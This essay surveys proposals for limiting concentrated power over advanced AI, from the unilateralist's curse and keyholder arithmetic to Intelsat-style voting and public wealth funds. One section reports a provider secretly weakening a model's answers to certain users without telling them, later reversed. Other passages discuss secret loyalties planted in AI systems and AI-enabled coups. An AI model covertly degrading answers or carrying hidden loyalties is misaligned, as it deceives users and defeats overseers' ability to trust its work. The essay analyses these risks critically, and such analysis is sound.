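People can cause a disaster even if all of them mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and each of whom can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing the design of a virus. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one person has to underestimate the harm.

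Suppose releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise.

| Who can release the model | Chance of a harmful release |
|---|---|
| One developer | 10% |
| Any of the five, acting alone | 41% |
| The five together, by majority vote | 0.9% |

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. In this example, the vote is safer than leaving the decision to a single developer because the others can outvote a developer who is mistaken. The curse is therefore an argument against letting each holder act alone, and only sometimes for having fewer holders. Voting would help less if all five developers relied on the same faulty test, and someone would have to enforce the result.

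In the late 1970s, an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's writer, Howard Morland, argued that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment continue as before. He may have been right about the politics, but he and his editors decided for everyone else that the risk of publishing was acceptable.

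*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the principle does badly when tested against history, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Many reforms and discoveries began with someone who ignored the majority. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to every agent. A developer who knows that four others have looked at the same model and held back has a reason to doubt its own optimism. Both objections are sound, but they matter less when an action is irreversible and could kill millions, whereas people can usually try something else after a failed reform.

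### Controlling chips and weights

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a nonproliferation policy for AI to keep catastrophic capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, as governments already try to do with nuclear material. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers. Developers would protect their models' weights from thieves, including their own employees, build in safeguards, and check the identity of customers who wanted access to dangerous functions.

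Under the strategy, rival states would instead deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at dominating the others. A few powerful countries would therefore keep the technology, but none could safely try to monopolise it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why giving more people dangerous capabilities might also mean giving them to people more likely to misuse them. Someone who can make a biological weapon today has usually trained for years and has a career to lose, while a disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the skill. AI could supply the skill, and Amodei fears this would remove a barrier that has kept people safe. He supports controls on chip exports, but he also lists AI companies, including his own, among the actors who might misuse AI to gain power.

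Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's restrictions on its Mythos models. Claude Mythos 5 and the public version, Claude Fable 5, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 refuses sensitive requests about biology or hacking, or passes them to a weaker model. The restrictions depend on keeping the weights secure. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, but did not think such states were making this a priority.

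The other weakness, which Toner identified, is that controls have to get stricter as any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach. Tightening them may be tolerable for as long as it takes to build defences. If no defence is possible, the controls would eventually resemble Bostrom's Panopticon.

### One national project

Some people would go further and combine a country's leading developers. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at all intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes such a project because rivals would notice it and might respond aggressively.

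Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, examines whether a single project would be more secure. A single project would give thieves fewer systems to attack and would probably get the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and with greater resources. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect. Forethought is unsure which effect would be larger, but sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects.

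A single project would also reduce racing between domestic developers, although a foreign rival might speed up in response. It would leave fewer organisations that could make a fatal mistake. If each of five projects had an independent 1% chance of disaster per year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 4.9% a year. Merging them would cut that risk by 3.9 percentage points if the merged project were only as accident-prone as each of its predecessors. The merger would reduce risk overall only if any new dangers it created added less than that.

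The main new danger of a monopoly is a coup. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, so a secret loyalty would be easier to hide without them. A monopoly also has no commercial need to sell its best systems, and could keep them for itself. It would probably work more closely with the government than several companies could, because a president would not have to divide his or her attention among them. This would leave fewer independent centres of power to resist a coup.

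Careful design could reduce the danger. The project might do only the initial training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt the models and sell access to them. Laws could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a monopoly, unlike competing companies, would not have to sell access to survive. It would do so only because a policy required it, and governments can reverse policies. Forethought had not seen a convincing plan for stopping a project from ignoring such limits once it had become very powerful.

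Supporters sometimes argue that a merger is inevitable because training costs keep rising. Forethought disagrees, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

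Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain and thinks that how well a project is run probably matters more than how many projects there are. It would change its mind if only a single project could be made secure, or if the spread of dangerous technology turned out to be a much greater threat than concentrated power. This position is reasonable and fits the arithmetic above, in which most of the safety comes from excluding thousands of holders and very little from excluding the last few.

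### Anthropic's hidden safeguard

A gatekeeper can misuse its position without seizing control of a country. In Konwinski's example, Anthropic secretly weakened its model's answers to some users. The case was small, but the company has explained its reasons in unusual detail.

Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The original text, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, announced a safeguard against using the model to help develop frontier models. When users asked for such help, Anthropic would make the answers less effective by methods such as altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Users would see no sign of this, whereas those who asked about hacking or biology would see when a weaker model took over. Someone who got a poor answer to a request for help with frontier AI development could not tell whether the model had made a mistake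 or Anthropic had interfered.

In the system card, Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It explained why it had hidden its own safeguard in a later statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it. A hidden one could be narrower and affect very few innocent users, which let the company release the model sooner.

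After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June it had revised the card. Flagged requests would now go visibly to the weaker model, and software developers would receive a reason for any refusal. In the revised card, Anthropic still acknowledges that the first version modified the model's capabilities while it was running, and that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping the restriction entirely would have been much better.

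In Anthropic's defence, it disclosed the policy in its own document and reversed it within two days. But the safeguard also hindered its competitors, so outsiders could not tell how much of the motive was safety. Making the safeguard visible also didn't answer Konwinski's main objection, since Anthropic was still making the decision alone. The quick reversal is another argument against a single project. Anthropic had to worry about losing customers and researchers to other companies, whereas a secret national monopoly would have had much less reason to back down, and its policy might never have been discovered.

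Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), see a wider conflict of interest, since the companies that know the most about the dangers of their models would also benefit from rules against competitors. Governments should therefore not rely on these companies alone. Governments can also control access badly. In June 2026 the American government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Asawa and Gonzalez considered its effect on safety debatable.

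Asawa and Gonzalez draw a useful lesson from nuclear weapons. The designs were secret, but independent scientists understood the physics well enough to warn the public and challenge the government. Fewer people outside AI companies now understand how the most capable systems work, and the companies decide which outsiders may test them. Asawa and Gonzalez want publicly supported institutions with the money and expertise to study frontier models for themselves. A country could set up such institutions and still keep the weights of its most dangerous models in very few hands.

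## The case for dividing control among several institutions

A country that lets only a few people control its most dangerous AI models must still decide what those people may do with them. Institutional pluralists would divide that decision among several institutions. They care less about how many people have a copy of a model than about how many must agree before anyone can use it dangerously. One data centre could hold the most powerful AI in the world without making its manager a dictator, as long as he needed the consent of people who were independent of him.

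### Madison's parchment barriers

Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) draws on the American founders to argue for dividing control among several institutions. Ball, a writer on AI policy, published the essay in September, about six weeks after joining OpenAI, and he says it speaks only for him. The title comes from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" would hold back people hungry for power. A parchment barrier is a written limit that nobody is in a position to enforce.

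Ball accepts the leverage argument and thinks people could lose their power while still voting in every election. But he opposes spreading power as thinly as possible. He argues that the founders wanted to set ambitious people and institutions against one another so that none could dominate. They borrowed their language from Newton's physics, and Ball points out that in a solar system moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun, so it is not maximally decentralised.

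He thinks the balance fails if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands or millions of people, or if one company or a small group of companies controls the economy. He would therefore allow collective action, kept as narrow as possible, against a small class of serious risks, and otherwise have the law favour individuals and small organisations. When an AI system does something that could injure bystanders or damage their property, someone should be able to trace the action to a responsible person or organisation. People should still be able to use AI anonymously in many settings.

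Ball admits that these principles conflict, and he doesn't yet say how to reconcile them. His comparison is also less reassuring than he intends, because the Sun has more than 99% of the solar system's mass. Madison's scheme was more specific. Congress controls the money, the president commands the army, and the courts can rule against both, so each has a means of resisting the others. Anyone designing a similar scheme for AI would have to specify what each institution controls.

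*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the separation of powers and federalism to AI more systematically. It maps how power flows among people, the state, businesses and certain AI systems. It treats these systems as a fourth actor because they already make consequential decisions with little human involvement, but it does not claim that they are persons. The map could help a legislator notice who gains when an agency automates its work. But calling an AI system an actor may make it easier for its owner to avoid blame, so Ball's rule that a human must answer for the system's actions seems the safer starting point.

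### Five keyholders

The earlier odds for five developers deciding on a release also apply to five people who share control of a dangerous AI system. Suppose each of them holds a key and has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to help misuse the system. If *n* people hold keys, *k* of them must act together, and each is corrupt with probability *p*, the chance that enough of them are corrupt is the sum of

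C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. When three of the five must agree, this gives 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.9%.

| Keys needed | Chance of abuse | Chance that corrupt keyholders can block proper use | Chance of abuse if one person appoints all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% | 28% |
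| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

Requiring all five keys almost eliminates abuse, but it also lets any one keyholder stop the system from working. That might be acceptable for launching an attack but disastrous for repelling one. Honest keyholders can also block a proper use because they are cautious, mistaken or out of reach, so requiring every key would block more proper uses than the table suggests. A majority rule protects slightly less against abuse, but the system usually works.

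The last column covers the case where the keyholders are not independent. Suppose one president appoints all five, and there is a 5% chance that the president is corrupt and chooses only accomplices. Otherwise each keyholder has a 5.3% chance of being corrupt, which keeps the overall chance for any one keyholder at 10%. The chance of abuse under the majority rule rises from 0.9% to 5.1%. Under the unanimous rule it rises from 0.001% to 5%, a five-thousandfold increase. Adding keyholders would not help, because a corrupt president would appoint those too.

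The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so the board offers less protection than its size suggests. To reduce this risk, different bodies can choose different keyholders, and long, staggered terms make it harder for one leader to replace everyone. Keyholders can also be linked in less visible ways. If all five take advice from the same AI system, a secret loyalty in that system could mislead them all.

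The arithmetic also holds only if nobody can use the system without the keys. If an engineer can copy the weights and run them elsewhere, the number of keyholders makes no difference.

### What Forethought would divide

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups proposes specific ways to apply this idea, and its most detailed proposals concern the armed forces. Commanders could keep the existing hierarchy and put each junior officer in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted to use thousands of them would still depend on human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together but obey only orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes to the weapons' objectives would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

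Forethought also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, so that no single one could cause a coup by tampering with its products. The suppliers would also need independent supply chains. If three drone manufacturers all used the same developer's AI to design and fly their drones, that developer could tamper with all three companies' drones. As a last resort, humans should have a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's cooperation.

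Legislators, judges and auditors would need information to check anyone. Forethought wants developers to tell them what their models can do, who is using them and for what, including models used only internally. Members of all the major parties should receive this information. Auditors should be able to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that trained it, because finding a secret loyalty in the model might require all of these. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights after training and keep copies in several places. A later mismatch would show that someone had altered the model.

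Contracts between developers and governments would give each side a veto over especially dangerous projects. Forethought considers this approach particularly promising because it is fairly easy to arrange.

Sharing capabilities could put dangerous ones in the wrong hands, so Forethought compares the risk of a coup with the risk of proliferation. It strongly opposes giving a dangerous capability to only one actor. Giving it to nobody is safe only if the safeguards hold, because the first person to get round them would become the sole holder. For the most dangerous capabilities, Forethought prefers a limited group of trusted institutions that can watch one another. Which institutions should be in the group depends on the capability. This preference fits the earlier point that a few extra holders add little danger compared with thousands.

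| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing it |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, then others |
| AI research | The developer's staff and outside auditors |
| Political and strategic advice | The public where possible, otherwise a wide range of institutions and all political parties |

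Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It hopes that they would make the attempt slower and more conspicuous, and that a leader who never sees an easy opportunity may never try. Executives would also have a respectable reason to abolish any security rules that slow down research. The protections are therefore most useful if governments adopt them early, before any leader has a strong interest in resisting them.

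### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a contract could restrain a government. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the dispute's origins in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

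American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

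At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that an enemy might sabotage, if it did not give in within three days. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the Department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

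Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with different results. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She permanently blocked one designation, as reported in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also noted that the Department could still choose its suppliers.

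On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers products whose maker might "manipulate" how they work. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if its intentions are good. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

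The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, apparently the same incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Judge Lin discussed. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also cited Anthropic's claim that a potential military operation would break its terms, although Amodei had said publicly that the company never objected to particular operations.

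On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. The Department began replacing Claude in its classified work before the courts had settled the case. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that it had nearly finished.

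Anthropic's restrictions existed almost entirely on paper. Judge Lin found that they were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Department used its model. Anthropic could protest or withdraw, but it could not stop a forbidden use, and withdrawing had little effect because the Department could turn to other suppliers. Two of Forethought's remedies therefore conflicted, because having several suppliers protects the state against a disloyal developer but also lets the state replace a developer that refuses its requests.

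The outcome might have been different if every supplier had insisted on the same terms. OpenAI says that its contracts with the Department forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Department may therefore have objected less to the limits than to how Anthropic worded them or insisted on them. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A law would be a better safeguard than a contract because the Department could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

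### The Baruch Plan

Dividing control between countries is harder, because no court can compel a great power to obey. The United States tried in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mines, and license and inspect the other stages. Once these controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

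The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. It would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls afterwards, but then the Americans would have lost their advantage before they could verify anything. Baruch also insisted that no great power should be able to veto sanctions against itself for violations. The Soviet Union expected other countries to outvote it and would not give up its veto.

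At the end of 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had no prospect of success, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan.

An agreement on AI would face the same sequencing problem, because the leader would want verification to start before it gave up its lead, and the others would want it to give up its lead first. The agreement might also be harder to verify. Inspectors can find a uranium plant or a large data centre, but a government that promised to surrender a model could keep a copy of the weights on a few disks.

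The Acheson–Lilienthal report, the American study behind Baruch's proposal, suggested placing the authority's plants in several countries, which is a useful idea for agreements that might break down. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs, and nobody would gain a sudden monopoly.

### Intelsat's weighted votes

Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, avoided some of these difficulties. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964, when American satellite technology was well ahead. Members paid for the system and voted in proportion to their shares. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with 61%, Western European countries had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia shared the remaining 8.5%.

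For important decisions, a proposal needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, which at first meant 73.5% of the votes. Comsat, the largest member, could block any such proposal but could not pass one alone. Even with the votes of the three other non-European partners, who held only 8.5% between them, it needed some European support. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's votes to its use of the satellites and capped them at 40% of the total on the governing board.

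In 2025 researchers at Forethought suggested Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. The model is attractive because the leading country would not have to give up its lead at the start. The United States could keep the largest vote while its allies gained a share of the benefits and a real ability to refuse. That is a more plausible offer than Baruch's, although it would leave much of the world outside. The Soviet Union was not a founding member of Intelsat and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

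Intelsat's founders also needed one another in a way that AI developers might not. An American satellite could not carry calls to France without a French ground station and telephone company, whereas an American company can use its own model without help from abroad. American developers do depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, which gives a few allies something to bargain with, but countries without such an asset would have to rely on American goodwill.

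### A partnership of middle-sized powers

Other countries could instead build a joint project of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes this for "AI bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some computing power but too little money to compete alone. It warns that these countries will otherwise have to choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and falling behind.

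Abecassis and colleagues argue that the cost of using AI grows with the number of users but the cost of training a model does not, so ten countries that train one model together each pay a tenth of what they would pay separately. They estimate that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, though they warn that such projections are unreliable. They propose concentrating researchers in a few main sites, letting members contribute money, machines, data or staff, and licensing the results to members.

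Sharing control might also make the technology harder to hoard. A single state can withhold a model whenever it sees an advantage in doing so, but parties that share control and have different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold it from everyone.

The partnership would start far behind the United States, which had the equivalent of almost 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips in October 2025. The other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. Europe planned five large facilities with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but these would mostly use American chips, so the US government could delay the project by blocking their sale. Abecassis and colleagues hope that clever methods can make up for some of the gap. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that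 figure includes people who emigrated to America long ago and may not want to leave.

The blueprint calls for oversight by member states, independence for the managers and faster decisions than in past international projects, but it is vague about who would decide what and sets no voting rule. It faces the same difficulty as in the keyholder table, because every extra veto protects members from abuse but also makes delay more likely. The plan's main purpose is to protect its members' independence. It would reduce concentrated power by adding a third centre of AI development, but it would do little to restrain the existing two.

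### A check can become a new power

Anyone who can stop a government or company from misusing AI has some power over that institution. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, objects to Anthropic having such power. He argues that a company the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's management.

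Giving an institution a veto also gives it power. This is a serious objection, but a power to refuse is usually less dangerous than a power to command. A company that will not let its model run a surveillance programme cannot use that refusal to run one itself. Refusing can still do great harm in an emergency, and someone with a veto can demand favours in return for not using it. A good arrangement would therefore limit each veto to a few specified uses and let another body, such as a court, overrule it quickly.

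Laws and rules for AI are sometimes ambiguous, and a committee might settle what they mean. Forethought warns that if the most powerful AI systems always obeyed the committee's interpretation, the committee could stage a coup by announcing that the law required one. Supreme courts have the last word on what the law means today, but soldiers and officials would probably ignore a court that awarded itself the powers of the president and the legislature. AI systems that always deferred to the committee would remove this protection. Forethought considers training AI to predict what the committee would say if it were acting in good faith, but admits that this is poorly defined.

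### Boards and treaties that give way

An institution can also keep its formal powers but lose the ability to use them. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board had complete formal authority over who ran the company, but the employees could undo its decision because OpenAI was worth little without them. If AI systems did most of the work, the result of such a dispute would depend on whose instructions those systems followed.

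Members can also leave a treaty or agree to end the shared control it created. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Intelsat's members turned it into a private company in 2001, after competition had made a shared satellite system less necessary, and this ended their system of weighted votes.

Boards and treaties can still be useful despite these failures, since even a temporary agreement can prevent a seizure of power while it lasts. But agreements are more likely to last when each party holds something the others cannot quickly replace. The countries in Intelsat had their ground stations, and OpenAI's employees had their skills. Anthropic had a model that the Department of War expected to replace in its classified systems within about seven months.

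## The case for spreading computing power, ownership and income

Agreements to share control tend to last when each party holds something the others need. Economic distributors apply this idea to ordinary people, who may lose their main source of bargaining power if machines can do their work. To replace it, they would give people material resources such as an income from AI, shares in the companies that own it, or some of the computing power that runs it. Without such resources, they argue, people cannot make much use of an open model or afford to take a company to court, even if they have the right to do both.

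Promising people an income is easier than persuading anyone to hand over shares or computing hardware, but an income is also easier to take away.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise now to give away part of any enormous profits they make later. A company would sign a binding contract with an organisation that distributes the money. The company would owe very little until its yearly profits passed about 1% of world output, the level the paper treats as a windfall.

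The payments rise in brackets, like income tax. The table applies the illustrative schedule to a firm whose profits equal 2% of world output, taking world output as a round $100 trillion.

| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Share of the slice owed | This firm's profits in the slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
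| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The firm would owe $209 billion, which is 0.209% of world output and about 10% of its profits. Sharing that equally among everyone alive would give each person roughly $25.

In 2018 only Saudi Aramco earned enough to leave the bottom bracket, and Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues think companies might sign because the obligation is so remote. They imagine a firm with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, that promise costs about $650 million today, not much more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return the firm might recruit idealistic researchers more easily and face less pressure for heavy taxes or nationalisation. The promise would be much more expensive for a firm that could already see a windfall coming,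 so companies have to sign before then.

A signatory might try to avoid its obligation by moving profits to a subsidiary or selling its AI to a company that had not signed. The contract could count the profits of the whole corporate group, and the price of any sale would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues admit other loopholes probably remain.

Even when a company offers to share its profits, the money may not reach the people it is meant to help. During the Second World War, Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

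The clause has a clear advantage over taxation because its money could go anywhere, while tax revenue mostly benefits citizens of the country that collects it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI’s Role in Reshaping Power Distribution* describes a related project, the Windfall Trust, which aims to build a global safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI.

The clause is a weak remedy for concentrated power, though. A firm whose profits equalled half of world output would give away about 44% of them and still keep profits worth 28% of world output. It would also give up none of the votes on its board.

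### Meade and Rawls on owning capital

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade imagined highly automated industries that needed few workers and made their owners very rich. Wages would fall, and many people would end up as servants to the owners. Meade thought a welfare state could relieve the poverty but would leave ownership unequal. He cared about ownership itself because someone with savings can live on them for a while, and so can refuse a bad job or walk away from a bully.

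Meade's remedies included what he called a property-owning democracy, in which most people would own a substantial amount of capital. The American philosopher John Rawls adopted the idea. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001) he contrasted it with welfare-state capitalism, which lets a small class own nearly all the means of production and then supplements the incomes of the poor. Rawls thought such a class would also come to control politics. A property-owning democracy would spread capital and education widely from the start, through measures such as taxes on inheritance, so that fewer people would need help later.

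Rawls and Meade therefore connect who owns the economy to who governs, which the Windfall Clause does not do. Their argument is plausible, since wealthy people can hire lobbyists and buy newspapers. But spreading a company's ownership among many people does not automatically give them power over it. Millions of people, for example, own shares through pension funds and have never influenced a board.

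### Public wealth funds

A government could hold the shares on everyone's behalf. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy, according to The Decoder, and could pay its returns directly to people. Wealth will increasingly go to those who "own the robots", so more people should own them, according to the reasoning described in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI named itself among the firms that might otherwise capture the gains. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory".

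Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his plan to make the leading AI companies hand over half of their stock. According to the summary of his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, this one-time tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations. A sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) would hold the shares and pay out 5% of its value each year.

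According to the summary, the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year, it could give every American just over $1,000 annually, which would be useful but would not replace a wage. American workers receive about 60% of the country's output, or roughly $55,000 a year for each resident. To pay that much at the same rate, the fund would have to be more than fifty times larger, although AI companies might be worth far more by the time they had replaced most workers.

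In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that companies trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without permission or payment. Seger and colleagues likewise describe sharing profits as a way to compensate the people whose work went into the training data. This is a reasonable case for payment, but it applies equally to writers outside the United States, and the fund would pay only Americans.

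Sanders also wants the government to use its voting shares, and as many board seats as the other owners have, to block harmful decisions. A seven-member commission, with no more than four members from any one party, would manage the fund. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

The seven people would cast half the votes in every large American AI company, which is a remarkable amount of power. Congress's list and the limit on party membership make it harder for a president to choose only accomplices, but a party that controlled both Congress and the presidency could probably find seven people it could rely on. Prewitt warns that a state controlling the leading models may stop answering to its citizens because it needs them less. A fund without votes would avoid this danger but give the public no more say than before.

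The American government has already tried voteless ownership outside AI. In 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and took no board seat. President Trump told TIME "I might" when asked whether he might do the same with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake.

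Critics dislike that offer for different reasons. The Fulcrum calls 5% too little and a single transfer temporary. It would prefer the Treasury to sell ten-year notes every month, invest the proceeds for a decade and keep the gains for the public. That could build a bigger fund, but taxpayers would bear the loss if the investments earned less than the interest on the notes. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want insurance against regulation. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the incentives perverse.

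Their suspicion is justified, because a government that owns part of an AI company loses money whenever it delays a dangerous model, and voters who depend on the dividend may punish it for the delay. A fund that owned a little of every industry would have less reason to protect AI companies in particular, and OpenAI's version at least allows such broad ownership.

### Anthropic's fund

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into its own public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Unlike the Windfall Clause, the plan would transfer shares before any windfall.

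Five percent of Anthropic was worth about $54 billion at the price of the company's share offering the following month. If the fund paid out 5% of that every year to Americans alone, each would receive about $8 a year.

Anthropic has not said who will benefit from its fund. It chose a limited-liability company for the fund, which can make payments to individuals that a charity cannot. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reports that such a company has to disclose less than a private foundation and does not have to distribute 5% of its assets each year. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting, told the outlet that the announcement was more an intention than an act. For now, Anthropic controls the fund, and its beneficiaries cannot demand anything from it.

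### Shares and grants for individuals

Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. He promised one share of his company SpaceX to "every kid in America" in 2027. The National valued this gift at about $10.7 billion, or $146 per child. Musk gave no details, but he might use Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each American child born between 2025 and 2028, and other donors can add to it.

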